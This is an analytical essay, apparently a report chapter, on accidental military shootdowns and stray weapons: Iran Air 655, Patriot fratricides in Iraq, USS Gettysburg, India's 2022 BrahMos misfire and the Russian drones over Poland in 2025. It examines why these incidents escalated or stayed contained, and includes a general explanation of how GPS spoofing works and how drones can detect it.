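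Fogarty's unclassified report also does not mention that the Vincennes had entered Iranian territorial waters. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, it did so about three minutes before opening fire on the gunboats. The data tapes showed the boats turning towards the cruiser at 10:12, a minute after Rogers had received permission to shoot at them. That timing became public only in 1992. Carlson thought the Vincennes had provoked the fight. Sailors on the Sides had nicknamed it "Robocruiser" a month earlier, after Rogers crowded an Iranian frigate that was lawfully searching a merchant ship.

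Crist had issued a letter of censure to the air-warfare adviser, but Crowe recommended withdrawing it and the defense secretary, Frank Carlucci, agreed, so nobody was punished. Both men said Iran bore a heavy responsibility, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. Iran did bear some responsibility, because the control tower at Bandar Abbas never warned the pilots of the gunfight ahead. In 1990 Rogers received the Legion of Merit for his service as the ship's commander, which many Iranians took as a reward for the killing.

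Aegis's sophistication probably made the official story harder to believe. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* asked how such a complex network of radar and computers could have mistaken an airliner for a fighter. Iranians could ask the same question and conclude that such an advanced ship could not have made such a crude mistake, so the attack must have been deliberate. Any state that advertises the accuracy of its weapons will have this problem when one of them errs.

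The evidence still points strongly to a mistake. Rogers told his headquarters that the aircraft was an F-14 three minutes before he fired, and Carlson, who became one of his harshest critics, heard him say he would shoot it down at 20 miles. Operators on the Vincennes addressed the aircraft over the radio as an "Iranian F-14". Conspirators would have had to stage all of this in advance. Recklessness is a much easier charge to support, given the chase into Iranian waters and the officer who didn't look at his own screen.

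### Why 290 deaths did not widen the war

Iran's foreign minister, Ali Akbar Velayati, presented its complaint to the United Nations Security Council in mid-July. Vice-President George H. W. Bush replied in person that the cruiser had acted in self-defence and that Iran should not have let an airliner fly over a battle. On 20 July the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 616, which expressed deep distress at the loss of the aircraft but did not condemn the United States.

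Two days earlier, Iran had announced that it accepted Resolution 598's demand for a ceasefire with Iraq, which it had resisted for a year. The fighting formally ended on 20 August. The Pentagon had released Fogarty's report the day before, according to ADST's *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iran Air Flight 655* (2014).

Iran had little to retaliate with. In a single day in April 1988, American forces had sunk or badly damaged two of its frigates and a missile boat. Iraq was winning on land and bombing Iranian oil installations. An attack on the US Navy would have given the United States a reason to join the war openly, and Iran's leaders were already looking for a way out of the war.

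Some historians think the shooting hastened Iran's decision to accept a ceasefire because Iranian leaders took it as a sign that the United States was about to enter the war on Iraq's side. If so, a mistaken belief that the attack was deliberate pushed Iran towards peace, whereas the usual fear is that such incidents will lead to escalation. But this outcome depended on Iran being exhausted and much weaker than the United States. A government that thought it could win, or that expected another attack whatever it did, might have responded to the same 290 deaths by fighting on.

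Two other circumstances probably helped. President Reagan acknowledged within hours that an American ship had destroyed the airliner and expressed regret, so the two governments never had to argue about who had fired. Iran could also pursue its claim without force. It sued the United States at the International Court of Justice in May 1989, and the two states settled in February 1996, before the court ruled. The United States paid $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims ex gratia, meaning without a legal duty to pay, and neither admitted liability nor formally apologised, according to The Black Vault. The court case came too late to prevent escalation in July 1988, but it gave both governments a way to settle the dispute once the danger had passed.

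### Patriot batteries over Iraq

On 23 March 2003 a Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. Two days later another Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot destroyed the battery with a missile. Nobody was hurt. About a week after that, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, whom Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* identifies as Lieutenant Nathan White.

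These batteries had orders to shoot down ballistic missiles, not aircraft, and could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the system had classified one of the jets as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile.

The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry into the loss of the Tornado partly blamed the Patriot system's classification rules. The software classified objects by how they flew. Its criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered types from all over the world, which made them much broader than the threat from Iraq required, and the Tornado met them as it descended towards the battery. The Patriot crew's equipment then sent the aircraft an identification request and received no reply, probably because the Tornado's transponder had lost power.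 Ding quotes the inquiry's finding that the crew had "about one minute to decide whether to engage". They fired in what they believed was self-defence.

The error that led to the F/A-18's loss was more unusual. Ding explains that when several Patriot radars stood close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could combine to create a false ballistic missile track, so even a crew that checked its screen carefully would have seen a missile.

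The Defense Science Board identified three broader failures. First, Mode IV, the military identification system, "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and the panel was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it. Second, batteries had weak links to other radars and sometimes to their own headquarters, so crews could seldom ask others what they saw. Third, the designers had built the Patriot's procedures for heavy missile attacks, in which people cannot keep up, and its operators had learned to trust the software. The panel recommended giving operators more control.

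The 2003 Iraq campaign was very different from a heavy missile attack. Patriots fired at nine enemy missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Two of the eleven targets the batteries fired at were friendly, even though this amounted to only about one mistaken shooting per 20,000 flights. As with the missile-warning satellites, a small error rate had a large effect because real threats were rare. An automatic procedure that is sensible against a barrage becomes dangerous when most aircraft overhead are friendly, even if its code hasn't changed.

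### USS Gettysburg, 2024

On 22 December 2024, more than 36 years after the Vincennes incident, another American cruiser with Aegis, USS Gettysburg, fired at the wrong aircraft. It was in the Red Sea protecting the carrier USS Harry S. Truman from drones and missiles launched by the Houthi movement in Yemen. According to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025), which summarises the Navy's investigation, the cruiser fired two missiles within about a minute at two American jets coming in to land. The first missile destroyed one jet just after its crew ejected. The second passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet.

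Much of the equipment was failing that night. The data link that shared aircraft positions across the group kept dropping out. Identification replies were out of date or missing, with an average of 11 breakdowns a day according to one account of the investigation. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed. Watchstanders did not know which identification functions were working, the captain had lost track of the situation, and the cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group. The investigators held the captain responsible and found that his decision was wrong given all the information available to him. The Navy later spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis.

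A legal officer elsewhere in the group noticed that one of the supposed missiles was marked with the blue symbol for a friendly track, and someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The crew either ignored calls to cease fire or did not hear them. They had also targeted a third jet as a possible threat but did not fire at it.

That sequence complicates a common argument about human control. Scharre (2016) argues in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* that a person who must approve each attack is a natural fail-safe, because that person can stop the weapon after one mistake, while a fully autonomous weapon might keep firing until it runs out of ammunition. The principle is sound, and the Gettysburg did stop after two shots. But the fail-safe works only if the person learns of the mistake before approving the next shot, and a minute was not long enough for the Gettysburg's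 crew to do so.

### Faulty machines, tired crews or bad software design

The cases differ in where the error occurred. Aegis tracked Flight 655 correctly, but the Vincennes crew misreported the data. In 2003, the Patriot software misidentified both jets and the crews accepted the result. On the Gettysburg, the crew had poor data and did not know how poor it was. This difference affects what a government can later prove. The Vincennes tapes showed that the system had worked and the crew had erred, so the leaked findings both embarrassed and relieved the Navy. A state whose software falsely detected a missile could show investigators a record of that missile, which would support its account.

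The distinction also affects the remedy. More automation might help if people misuse correct data, while more human control might help if the software is wrong. The Navy and the Army could therefore each have drawn a sensible lesson from its own accident and adopted opposite policies.

Ding compares three explanations of how software contributes to military accidents. According to the theory of normal accidents, disasters are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, meaning that one event quickly triggers the next and leaves little time to intervene. The false ballistic missile detection that led to the shootdown of the F/A-18 fits this theory well, since it arose from an interaction among several radars that would have been difficult to foresee. The reused track number on the Vincennes would also fit.

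Scholars of high-reliability organisations are more hopeful. They point to groups such as the crews of nuclear aircraft carriers, who manage dangerous technology safely through training, respect for expertise and a habit of learning from failure. The crew of the Vincennes lacked some of these qualities. Ding cites a Newsweek investigation in which a fellow officer recalled that the tactical officer disliked computers and stuck notes on his screen. The Gettysburg had spent only a few days with her group, which suggests a similar weakness. But even a better crew could not have repaired the Patriot's identification system in one minute.

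Ding's own theory is that the problem began earlier, with how the armed forces buy software. Under the "waterfall" method, officials fix the requirements first, contractors build to them, and users try the system only near the end, when changes have become too expensive. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA in the 1970s, had served on ships with forerunners of Aegis. He wanted the Aegis display to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and he told Ding that he ended up screaming at his boss about it. The display went to sea without the indicator, so sailors in combat had to subtract altitude readings taken at different moments themselves. Government auditors also found that crews in Aegis trials could guess when and from where the test attacks would come.

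The Patriot evidence also supports him. Test officials found before the war that the system could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody corrected the fault or included it in operators' training. Because testers had predicted this kind of accident, it wasn't an unforeseeable product of complexity.

Ding's theory does more to explain why these systems were hard to use than why they failed on a given day. The American armed forces bought most of their large systems by the waterfall method, including many that have never shot down a friendly aircraft. Ding's contrasting case was an Air Force planning tool that its programmers kept adapting during the evacuation of Kabul in 2021, but it involved aircraft schedules over 17 days and no weapons. A climb indicator also might not have saved Flight 655. Crowe doubted that the altitude reports had determined Rogers's decision to fire,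 although Crist thought the last of them "may have been pivotal". Still, the indicator would have cost very little, and Crowe recommended considering one after the accident.

### Whose aircraft it was

An American Patriot missile killed two British airmen in 2003, and Britain held an inquiry. The two countries were fighting on the same side, so the British government had no reason to suspect that the attack was deliberate. The downing of the F/A-18 and of the jet over the Red Sea led to investigations, software fixes and training courses. Only the downing of the Iranian airliner reached the UN Security Council. It was also by far the deadliest case and the only one with civilian victims, so the victims' nationality cannot fully explain the different response.

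The attack on the Stark is a better comparison, because the dead were American and the attacker was a foreign state. Iraq called the attack a mistake and apologised, and the United States accepted this within days. Washington favoured Iraq in the war and saw Iran as the main danger in the Gulf. If an Iranian pilot had fired the same missiles, Washington would have received the same explanation very differently. The revised rules that followed the attack encouraged captains to fire earlier, and Fogarty listed the memory of the Stark among the influences on Rogers.

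The F-16 over Iraq shows how an error can provoke an attack when neither side knows the other's nationality. Its pilot detected a radar locking on, took it for an enemy battery and destroyed it. Both units belonged to the same armed forces, and neither acted out of malice. The exchange ended there because both answered to the same commanders, who could tell everyone what had happened. The jets near the Gettysburg could call the ship over a shared radio circuit, but the pilots of Flight 655 had none, and their government learned what had happened from the country that had shot them down.

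## The Indian missile that landed in Pakistan in 2022

On the evening of 9 March 2022 an Indian air force crew accidentally launched a cruise missile, which crashed 124 km inside Pakistan. Both countries have nuclear weapons, and they have fought three wars. India took two days to admit the launch. The missile injured nobody, Pakistan did not fire back, and the dispute went no further than diplomatic complaints.

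The missile was a BrahMos, a supersonic weapon that India developed with Russia. A BrahMos does not select its own targets, so it is not fully autonomous, and people launched this one. But according to *Flying Under The Radar*, a reconstruction by the Federation of American Scientists, it flew a stored route and apparently had no self-destruct mechanism. Nobody could stop it after launch, and Pakistan's officers had to interpret it much as they would a malfunctioning autonomous weapon.

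### From an inspection to Mian Channu

According to Rediff (2022), India's defence minister, Rajnath Singh, told parliament that the missile was released "during routine maintenance and inspection" at around 7 p.m. Indian time. The air force gave more detail two years later in Delhi High Court, where an officer was challenging his dismissal. As part of the inspection, a road convoy was to move a launcher loaded with live missiles. Somebody should first have disconnected the missiles' "combat connectors" from a junction box, but nobody did. According to The Week's *Firing of Brahmos missile to Pakistan* (2024), the air force said the crew knew the connectors were still attached and failed to stop the launcher's commander from "committing an unsafe act of launching the Combat Missile".

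The connector left in place does not fully explain the launch. Indian defence sources cited by FAS said that a launch also required someone to bypass mechanical and software locks and enter launch codes.

Pakistan's military described the flight at a press conference the next day. The times below are Pakistani, half an hour behind India's.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 18:43:43 | Pakistani radar detects the missile near Sirsa, 104 km inside India, at 40,000 ft and heading south-west |
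| Between 18:43:43 and 18:46:45 | After another 70 to 80 km, the missile turns north-west towards Pakistan |
| 18:46:45 | It crosses the border |
| 18:50:29 | It crashes near the town of Mian Channu |

Pakistani officers said they had tracked the missile from its point of origin near Sirsa. Indian officials said it was launched near Ambala, about 175 km from Sirsa. FAS thinks India is probably right, because there is a known BrahMos base near Ambala and none near Sirsa. If so, Pakistani radar missed the first few minutes of the flight. Pakistan's figures are also hard to reconcile. Dawn (2022) reported that the missile reached Mach 3 and covered 124 km of Pakistani territory in 3 minutes and 44 seconds, but that distance and time give an average speed of just under Mach 2 at 40,000 feet. The missile may have slowed down, or the track may have been less exact than the officers implied.

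The two sides also disagreed about where the missile was going. Pakistani officers thought it had been heading for a firing range in Rajasthan before it turned. Indian defence sources said it was following its wartime route, but that "certain factors" had kept any preset target out of danger. FAS suggests that the crew had loaded that route without selecting a final target. Unnamed people told Bloomberg that the missile did not arm itself because it never reached its intended destination. On either account, the missile may well have carried a warhead that never became live, although Pakistan called it "certainly unarmed".

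### Two days without an explanation

The first local reports said that a trainer aircraft or a drone had crashed into a cold-storage facility, but Pakistan's air force already knew that this was wrong. According to Indian press reports that FAS cites, it grounded all military and civilian aircraft for nearly six hours and put front-line bases and strike aircraft on high alert. The bases stayed on alert until 14 March, three days after India had admitted the accident, so the admission alone did not reassure Pakistan's commanders.

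Bloomberg's *Errant Indian Missile Nearly Led to Pakistan Retaliatory Strike* (2022) reported that Pakistan prepared to launch a similar missile at India but held back because an initial assessment suggested that something was amiss. The report relies on unnamed sources, and neither country's military answered Bloomberg's questions. The account is plausible because Pakistani officers said publicly that they had taken "whatever tactical actions had to be taken". But preparing a missile falls well short of deciding to fire it, and no public evidence shows how close anyone came to that decision.

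India had said nothing when Pakistan's military held a press conference on the evening of 10 March. The military's spokesman, Major General Babar Iftikhar, declined to guess at the cause and said it was for India to explain. On 11 March the Indian defence ministry issued a three-paragraph statement that blamed a "technical malfunction" and called the incident "deeply regrettable", according to DW's *India reports 'accidental firing' of missile into Pakistan* (2022).

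Pakistan found this inadequate. Its government asked in *Indian Official Acceptance of Accidental Firing of Missile* (Press Information Department, 2022) whether India kept missiles ready for launch during maintenance, why no self-destruct mechanism had worked, and why India had not informed Pakistan at once. It also asked whether the armed forces or "some rogue elements" had been handling the weapon. It demanded a joint investigation, which India never granted.

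India's explanation soon changed from a technical fault to human error. FAS points out that the government had a financial reason to prefer blaming human error, because in January it had signed a contract worth almost $375 million to sell the BrahMos to the Philippines. The air force's inquiry heard 16 witnesses, according to Editorji's *IAF reveals what led to accidental BrahMos missile firing towards Pakistan*. In August the government dismissed a group captain, a wing commander and a squadron leader. The wing commander, Abhinav Sharma, argued in court that he could not have prevented the launch. Pakistan replied that individual error could not account for faults in the whole system. Whatever Pakistan's motives, the objection is fair, because the inquiry gave no public explanation of the locks and launch codes.

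Some Pakistanis still believe that India launched the missile on purpose. The EurAsian Times describes a Pakistani study which argues that a live missile with a programmed route must have been a test of Pakistan's reaction. But a missile kept ready for war would also be expected to have a stored wartime route. The United States said it had no indication that the launch was anything but an accident, and a government running a secret test would have had little reason to admit the launch and then dismiss three officers. India refused a joint investigation, however, which made the theory harder to disprove.

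### Why Pakistan did not retaliate

Pakistani radar followed the missile for almost seven minutes, long enough for officers to see that it was alone but probably not to agree on a response. Christopher Clary, a specialist on South Asia, told Bloomberg that even if Pakistani radar had tracked the missile, there would have been only minutes or seconds to coordinate a response. The time after the crash was more useful because nothing had exploded, no second missile followed, and Pakistan lost nothing by waiting. Petrov had also reasoned in 1983 that the apparent attack was too small to be real, but Pakistani officers could inspect the wreckage.

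Relations between the two states were also unusually calm. According to a Stimson Center analysis (2024), the ceasefire they had renewed in February 2021 was holding, and Pakistan was preoccupied with its Afghan border and India with its Chinese one. Pakistani officers told reporters that they had not tried to shoot the missile down because their peacetime procedures differ from their wartime ones.

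Changing the circumstances one at a time suggests which of them mattered most.

If the warhead had exploded at the same spot, Pakistan would have lost its best early evidence that the launch was an accident. Pakistani officers might well have waited anyway, because there was only one missile and it landed far from any important target. But their government would have found it much harder to leave the matter to diplomats.

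The missile could also have killed people without exploding. It passed close to several airliners, and India had issued no warning to pilots. A collision might not have made the launch look more deliberate, since nobody fires a surface-to-surface missile to hit an airliner, but a hundred deaths would have led even people who believed it was an accident to demand retaliation. Iran was too weak to act on such demands after the United States shot down one of its airliners in 1988, but Pakistan had missiles of its own.

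The missile flew 124 km into Pakistan, and it would have looked far more deliberate if it had hit an air base runway. If it was flying a wartime route, it could have come down near a real target.

The political timing may have mattered most. In February 2019, India and Pakistan both carried out air strikes after a suicide bombing in Kashmir. During that crisis, Pakistan's prime minister, Imran Khan, told parliament that there had been a threat of a missile attack the night before and that the army had stood ready to retaliate, according to Arab News' *India, Pakistan threatened to unleash missiles at each other*. If the BrahMos had appeared on radar that night, it would have looked like the attack Pakistan was expecting.

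Better tracking does not always make an accident safer. If Pakistani radar had missed the missile, the air force might have spent the evening looking for a lost trainer aircraft, with nobody preparing to retaliate. The danger would have come later, when investigators identified the wreckage and realised that India had not disclosed the launch.

### The gap in the rules and the unused hotline

The closest agreement to this case, which India and Pakistan signed in Islamabad on 3 October 2005, does not cover cruise missiles like this one. Its standard notice form, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2005), applies to test flights of surface-to-surface ballistic missiles launched from land or sea. Each side must give at least 72 hours' notice and keep the flight path away from the border, according to *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan* (Kimball, 2022). A ballistic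 missile burns its fuel early and then coasts along an arc, whereas a cruise missile flies under power like an aircraft and can turn, as this one did.

According to the Stimson Center, the agreement omits cruise missiles because the two governments saw ballistic missiles mainly as nuclear weapons when they negotiated it. Pakistan has since built nuclear-capable cruise missiles, but India says its own are conventional and does not want an agreement that would suggest otherwise. After the accident, several analysts proposed extending the agreement to cruise missiles. India had little incentive to agree, since it could call the misfire an isolated event and regarded any new agreement as a concession to Pakistani criticism.

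The extension would have done little here, because India could not have given 72 hours' notice of an accidental launch. It might even have made the missile more alarming, since Pakistani officers could have ruled out a stray test at once, leaving only an accident or an attack.

A less formal commitment did apply. A hotline connects the two armies' directors-general of military operations. When they renewed the ceasefire in February 2021, they also promised to use the hotline to "resolve any unforeseen situation or misunderstanding". A missile flying into Pakistan by mistake was clearly such a situation, but India did not call.

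No official has explained why India did not use the hotline to alert Pakistan. Bloomberg's sources said that air force officers were busy shutting down their missile systems to prevent further launches. That could account for the first hour, but not for two days. Singh told parliament that India had learned only "later" that the missile had landed in Pakistan, though an air force that knew the stored route should have had a good idea where it was heading. The hotline belonged to the army and the missile to the air force, so a call would have required one service to report another's mistake to a rival state. Embarrassment and a policy of minimal contact with Pakistan probably explain the rest of the delay.

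Pakistan did not use the hotline either. Its officers had watched the missile cross the border and could have asked about it that evening. Asking would not have committed Pakistan to anything, and India would have had to either admit the accident or lie.

### The same accident in May 2025

Three years later, the two countries fought for four days. Gunmen had killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir on 22 April 2025. India blamed Pakistan and, on 7 May, struck nine sites that it called terrorist infrastructure. The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025) describes the conflict as the first in which India used cruise missiles against Pakistan, apparently including the BrahMos, and the first in which both sides used drones to cause damage. It found no evidence that either side's crewed aircraft had entered the other's airspace.

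In *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis*, which is based on 30 interviews with experts and former officials from both countries, McClafferty (2026) argues that an accident like the one in 2022 could have looked like a deliberate attack and led to immediate retaliation. Drones added to the risk, because many were flying near the border and any of them could malfunction and cross it. McClafferty concludes that no accidental escalation occurred and that both governments escalated mainly by choice.

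The danger of an accident would have depended on its timing. India stressed on 7 May 2025 that it had spared Pakistan's military, so a stray BrahMos that hit an air base that night would have contradicted its central message. By the morning of 10 May, India had deliberately struck eleven air bases, and a mistaken hit on a twelfth might have made little difference. But a stray missile that evening, after a ceasefire had taken effect, would have looked like a betrayal. An accident may therefore be most dangerous when it breaks a limit that both sides are still observing, even if fighting is heavier at other times.

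The weapon would also have been more dangerous. If the 2022 missile failed to arm because nobody had selected a final target, that protection would be missing in a war, when crews load real targets. Pakistan would also have had less time to judge what was coming. Herald Goa's *Moment of Crisis* reports a Pakistani aide as saying that the country had reacted to a BrahMos launch within seconds. CISS, a Pakistani think tank, argues that doubt about a BrahMos's warhead would force Pakistan to assume the worst. American intelligence lists the missile as conventional, so the fear may be exaggerated, but Pakistani officers would act on what they believed in those minutes. One of the bases India struck, Nur Khan, is close to the headquarters that controls Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Former Indian officers told McClafferty that India had not meant to threaten those weapons, but Pakistan could not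 have known that at the time.

An honest apology might not have worked either. Fabricated recordings circulated during the fighting, including some of Indian officials apologising to Pakistan. If a real apology for a stray missile had spread online, it could easily have looked like another fake. A call on the hotline would at least have confirmed who was speaking, though not whether he was telling the truth.

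The hotline did help end the fighting. India says it used the line on 7 May to tell Pakistan that its strikes were limited, but Pakistan still considered them an act of war. At 8:45 a.m. Pakistani time on 10 May, Pakistan's director of military operations tried to call his Indian counterpart, who was reportedly in a meeting and did not take the call. Meanwhile, the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, was calling both governments. According to an Indian newspaper report that McClafferty cites, Rubio told India that Pakistan was willing to stop, and India's foreign minister replied that the offer had to come through the hotline. The two directors spoke at 12:45 p.m. and, in a second call at 3 p.m., agreed to a ceasefire starting at 4:30 p.m.

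India says the two countries settled the matter between themselves, whereas Pakistan credits American mediation. Both accounts could be true if outside pressure persuaded the governments to stop and the hotline gave their armies a way to arrange it. Several of McClafferty's interviewees said the directors can work out terms only after political leaders have decided to stop.

That arrangement works better for a ceasefire than for an accident. On 10 May Pakistan waited four hours for a conversation, while the 2022 missile crossed the border about three minutes after radar detected it. Even a perfect hotline could not have stopped a reply launched while the missile was still in the air. A hotline could have helped in the hours afterwards, but only if an Indian officer had been allowed to report the accident before ministers decided whether to admit it.

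## Drones over Poland in 2025 and falsified position signals

At least 19 Russian drones flew into Poland on the night of 9–10 September 2025, during a Russian air raid on Ukraine. Officers in Belarus, Russia's ally, warned the Polish military that drones were coming. In 2022, by contrast, India told Pakistan nothing for two days, though it eventually admitted an accident. More than a year after the Polish incident, it is still unclear whether Russia sent the drones into Poland or they lost their way.

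Most of the drones over Poland were Gerberas, cheap aircraft that Russia often sends without explosives to distract air defences. A Gerbera follows a stored route and, like the BrahMos, doesn't choose targets, so the case mainly shows how governments interpret what a machine has done. Outsiders can also change a drone's course by interfering with the satellite signals it uses to navigate, so a third party may be responsible for the error.

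### Seven hours over Poland

The first drone crossed the border at about 11:30 p.m. and the last incursion came at 6:30 a.m., according to The War Zone's *After Unprecedented Night Of Downing Drones Over Poland* (2025). Prime Minister Donald Tusk told parliament that day that there had been 19 drones. *NATO Downs Russian Drones over Poland* (Liang, 2025) gives a later figure of 21. Investigators eventually found that more than 30 had come down across the country, according to Rzeczpospolita's *30 dronów wleciało do Polski we wrześniu 2025 r. Kto kierował nalotem?* (2026). Newsday (2025) reports that the deepest wreckage was about 554 km inside Poland.

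Polish F-16s and Dutch F-35s took off to intercept the drones, supported by an Italian early-warning aircraft, a NATO tanker and a German Patriot battery, according to Forecast International's *Poland, NATO Allies Shoot Down Russian Drones Violating Airspace* (2025). The jets shot down three drones and probably a fourth, the first time NATO aircraft had engaged a threat in allied airspace. Most of the drones crashed without being shot down.

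A NATO missile did some of the worst damage. It smashed the roof of a retired couple's house in the village of Wyryki-Wola, and the owner said a drone had done it. A week later, Meduza's *Malfunctioning missile fired from F-16 fell on Polish house* (2025) relayed a Polish newspaper report that an AIM-120 missile from a Polish F-16 had lost its guidance and landed without exploding. Prosecutors later found instead that an F-35 had fired an AIM-9X Sidewinder and that its warhead had exploded on the house, according to hromadske's *Poland closes probe into F-35 missile that hit house* (2026). The explosion also damaged neighbouring buildings and two cars, but hurt nobody. The prosecutors found no crime, because the pilots and their commander had acted lawfully against an immediate threat. Whether a person or the equipment failed remains secret, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Rakieta w Wyrykach,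 Dlaczego śledztwo zostało utajnione?* (2026). If the couple had died, Poles would probably have spent the first week believing that a Russian drone had killed them.

Poland asked for consultations under Article 4 of NATO's founding treaty, which a member can invoke when it believes its territory, independence or security is threatened. Article 5 treats an armed attack on one member as an attack on all. Tusk said that shooting down the drones had changed the political situation and justified a formal request, according to *Poland Says 19 Russian Drones Violated Airspace as NATO Jets Intercept Threats* (Litnarovych, 2025). He also said that Poland was closer to open conflict than at any time since the Second World War, but "not at war". On 12 September NATO announced Eastern Sentry, a new air-defence mission along its eastern border.

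NATO could do all this without deciding what Russia had intended. Its commander in Europe, General Alexus Grynkewich, said publicly that he did not yet know whether the act was intentional. Stronger air defences help against both deliberate probes and lost drones, so allies who disagreed about the cause could still agree on the response. The response also stayed within NATO's own airspace, which gave Russia little to retaliate against.

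### Attack, probe or navigation failure

According to PCh24.pl's *Zeszłoroczny atak dronów niewyjaśniony. Prokuratura umorzyła śledztwo* (2026), an attempt to destroy something in Poland is the least likely explanation for the drones, because most of them had no warheads. Poland, Lithuania and Ukraine jointly accused Russia of a "deliberate and coordinated strike", but the Polish foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, soon described it as a test of NATO's readiness.

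The first argument that the incursion was a deliberate test is the number of drones. Clingendael (2025), a Dutch think tank, thought it unlikely that dozens had strayed by accident. Justin Bronk, an air-power specialist quoted in the BBC's *Accidental or deliberate?*, noted that earlier incursions had involved only one or a few drones, which a guidance fault could explain more easily.

The number of drones is weaker evidence of intent than it seems. Lillis, Khurshudyan and Bertrand report in *Intel officials are split on whether Russia deliberately flew drones into Poland* that Russia often programs its drones in bulk, so 19 or 20 that met the same Ukrainian jamming could all react in the same way. They may all have strayed for a single reason, as the five false launch warnings Petrov received in 1983 had a single cause.

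The distance the drones flew is harder to explain. A senior Ukrainian official said he had "never witnessed such huge deviations" in more than three years of war. Investigators also found Polish SIM cards in the drones. A SIM card could let a drone communicate through Polish phone masts, which suggests that somebody expected it to fly near them, though a drone over Ukraine can also reach masts close to the border. The United Nations' *Poland Airspace Breach Sparks Security Council Emergency Meeting as Allies Vow Defense* reports that Russia's UN representative said it was "physically impossible" for the drones to have reached Poland because their maximum range was 700 km. But the wreckage was in Poland, and Liang writes that Polish authorities and several news organisations identified it as Russian. If ordinary Gerberas couldn't fly that far, somebody may have modified these, which would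 suggest planning.

The best evidence for navigation failure is the flight pattern. A senior Western intelligence official told Lillis and her colleagues that the drones seemed to be lost and trying to regain a satellite signal. A Russian drone expert also pointed out that decoys carry cheaper receivers than armed drones and are easier to jam. The absence of warheads fits either explanation. Russia might have used decoys to probe NATO without killing anyone, but it also sends decoys on almost every raid, so these could have strayed from one.

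Belarus's warning also seemed to point to an accident. General Pavel Muraveika, chief of the Belarusian general staff, said that his forces had tracked drones that "veered off course due to electronic jamming from both sides", had shot some down, and had exchanged information with their neighbours between 11 p.m. and 4 a.m., according to a statement published by the Glubokoye District Executive Committee, a local authority in Belarus. His Polish counterpart, General Wiesław Kukuła, confirmed the warning, called it "helpful" and said that Poland had told Belarus about drones heading the other way. Preiherman (2025) notes in *Belarus and Poland Share Military Information Despite Worsening Political Relations* that Kukuła was surprised, because Poland had announced the closure of its whole border with Belarus only a day earlier.

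The warning is good evidence that Belarus did not want to be blamed, but much weaker evidence of what Russia wanted, because Belarusian radar operators could see where the drones were going without knowing why. Samuel Bendett, a specialist in Russian military technology, told CNN that the incursion might have been "intentional to make it look unintentional". That is possible, but anyone who accepts it can treat every sign of an accident as deliberate, so no evidence could show that the incursion was an accident.

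One senior American officer put the chance that the incursion was deliberate at 50%. A better explanation than either a planned probe or an innocent fault may be that Russian planners sent cheap drones towards western Ukraine through heavy jamming, knowing that some might end up in Poland and not caring much. That would be reckless, which is how NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, described Russia's conduct whether or not it was deliberate. In October 2026 Polish military prosecutors closed their investigation, having established where the drones took off but not who was responsible.

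### How a receiver finds its position and how others can mislead it

A navigation satellite constantly broadcasts its own position and the time. A receiver notes when the signal arrives and calculates how far it has travelled:

distance to the satellite = speed of light × (time of arrival − time of sending)

Three such distances would fix a position near the Earth if the receiver had a perfect clock. Because its clock is a cheap one, the clock's error is a fourth unknown, and the receiver needs a fourth satellite to solve for it. The timing has to be extremely accurate, since light travels about 300 metres in a millionth of a second.

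Satellite navigation signals come from roughly 20,000 km away and are very faint when they arrive. If jamming blocks them, the receiver can detect the loss and the drone can switch to another navigation method. Spoofing instead gives the receiver a false position, with no obvious sign that anything is wrong. According to United24 Media's *Russia Is Redirecting Ukrainian Drones Into NATO Airspace*, the autopilot behaves as if it were flying to its destination while the drone actually goes somewhere else.

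The usual defence is to compare the satellite position with one that doesn't depend on radio. An inertial system measures the drone's acceleration and turning, then calculates how far it has moved from its starting point. Small errors accumulate, making the estimate less accurate over time. In an invented example, a drone's inertial estimate could be wrong by up to 5 km after an hour. If the satellite position is 80 km from that estimate, something is wrong with the signal and the drone should ignore it. If the gap is 3 km, the drone can't tell whether the signal is false or its own estimate has drifted. *Lost or Redirected?* (2026), an article on the regional news site bb.lv, gives the example of a drone whose satellite receiver reports the Russian city of Tver while its own instruments put it near Pskov, hundreds of kilometres away. The article credits artificial intelligence with noticing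 the mismatch, but comparing the two positions doesn't require it.

A drone that detects false signals may still get lost. Once it rejects the satellite position, it has only its inertial estimate, which after several more hours could be wrong by enough to take the drone across a border. A camera can help correct this error by comparing the ground below with stored images, but cloud can hide the ground, and forest, snow or open water may offer few landmarks.

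### Ukrainian drones in the Baltic states

In 2026, Ukrainian drones sent to attack Russian oil ports on the Baltic Sea flew close to Lithuania, Latvia, Estonia and Finland. By May, the three Baltic states had had at least 24 drone incidents since the start of 2025, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *At least 24 drone incidents recorded in Baltic states* (2026). On 25 March, one Ukrainian drone hit the chimney of the Auvere power station in Estonia and another crashed in Latvia. The Latvian defence ministry suspected that Russian electronic warfare had misdirected them, according to DFRLab's *Russian narratives about Baltic drone incursions miss Europe, land in Global South* (2026). On 29 March, two more Ukrainian drones came down in Finland, and Ukraine formally apologised.

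The most serious of these incidents happened on 7 May, when drones crossed from Russia into Latvia and at least one hit an oil depot in the town of Rēzekne, damaging four empty tanks. The Latvian Ministry of Defence's *Unmanned aerial vehicles from russia enter Latvian airspace* stated that investigators could not yet confirm whose drones they were, but that Russia was responsible because it had started the war and its jamming could divert Ukrainian drones. Even after Ukraine acknowledged the drones as its own, Latvia saw no reason to invoke Article 4.

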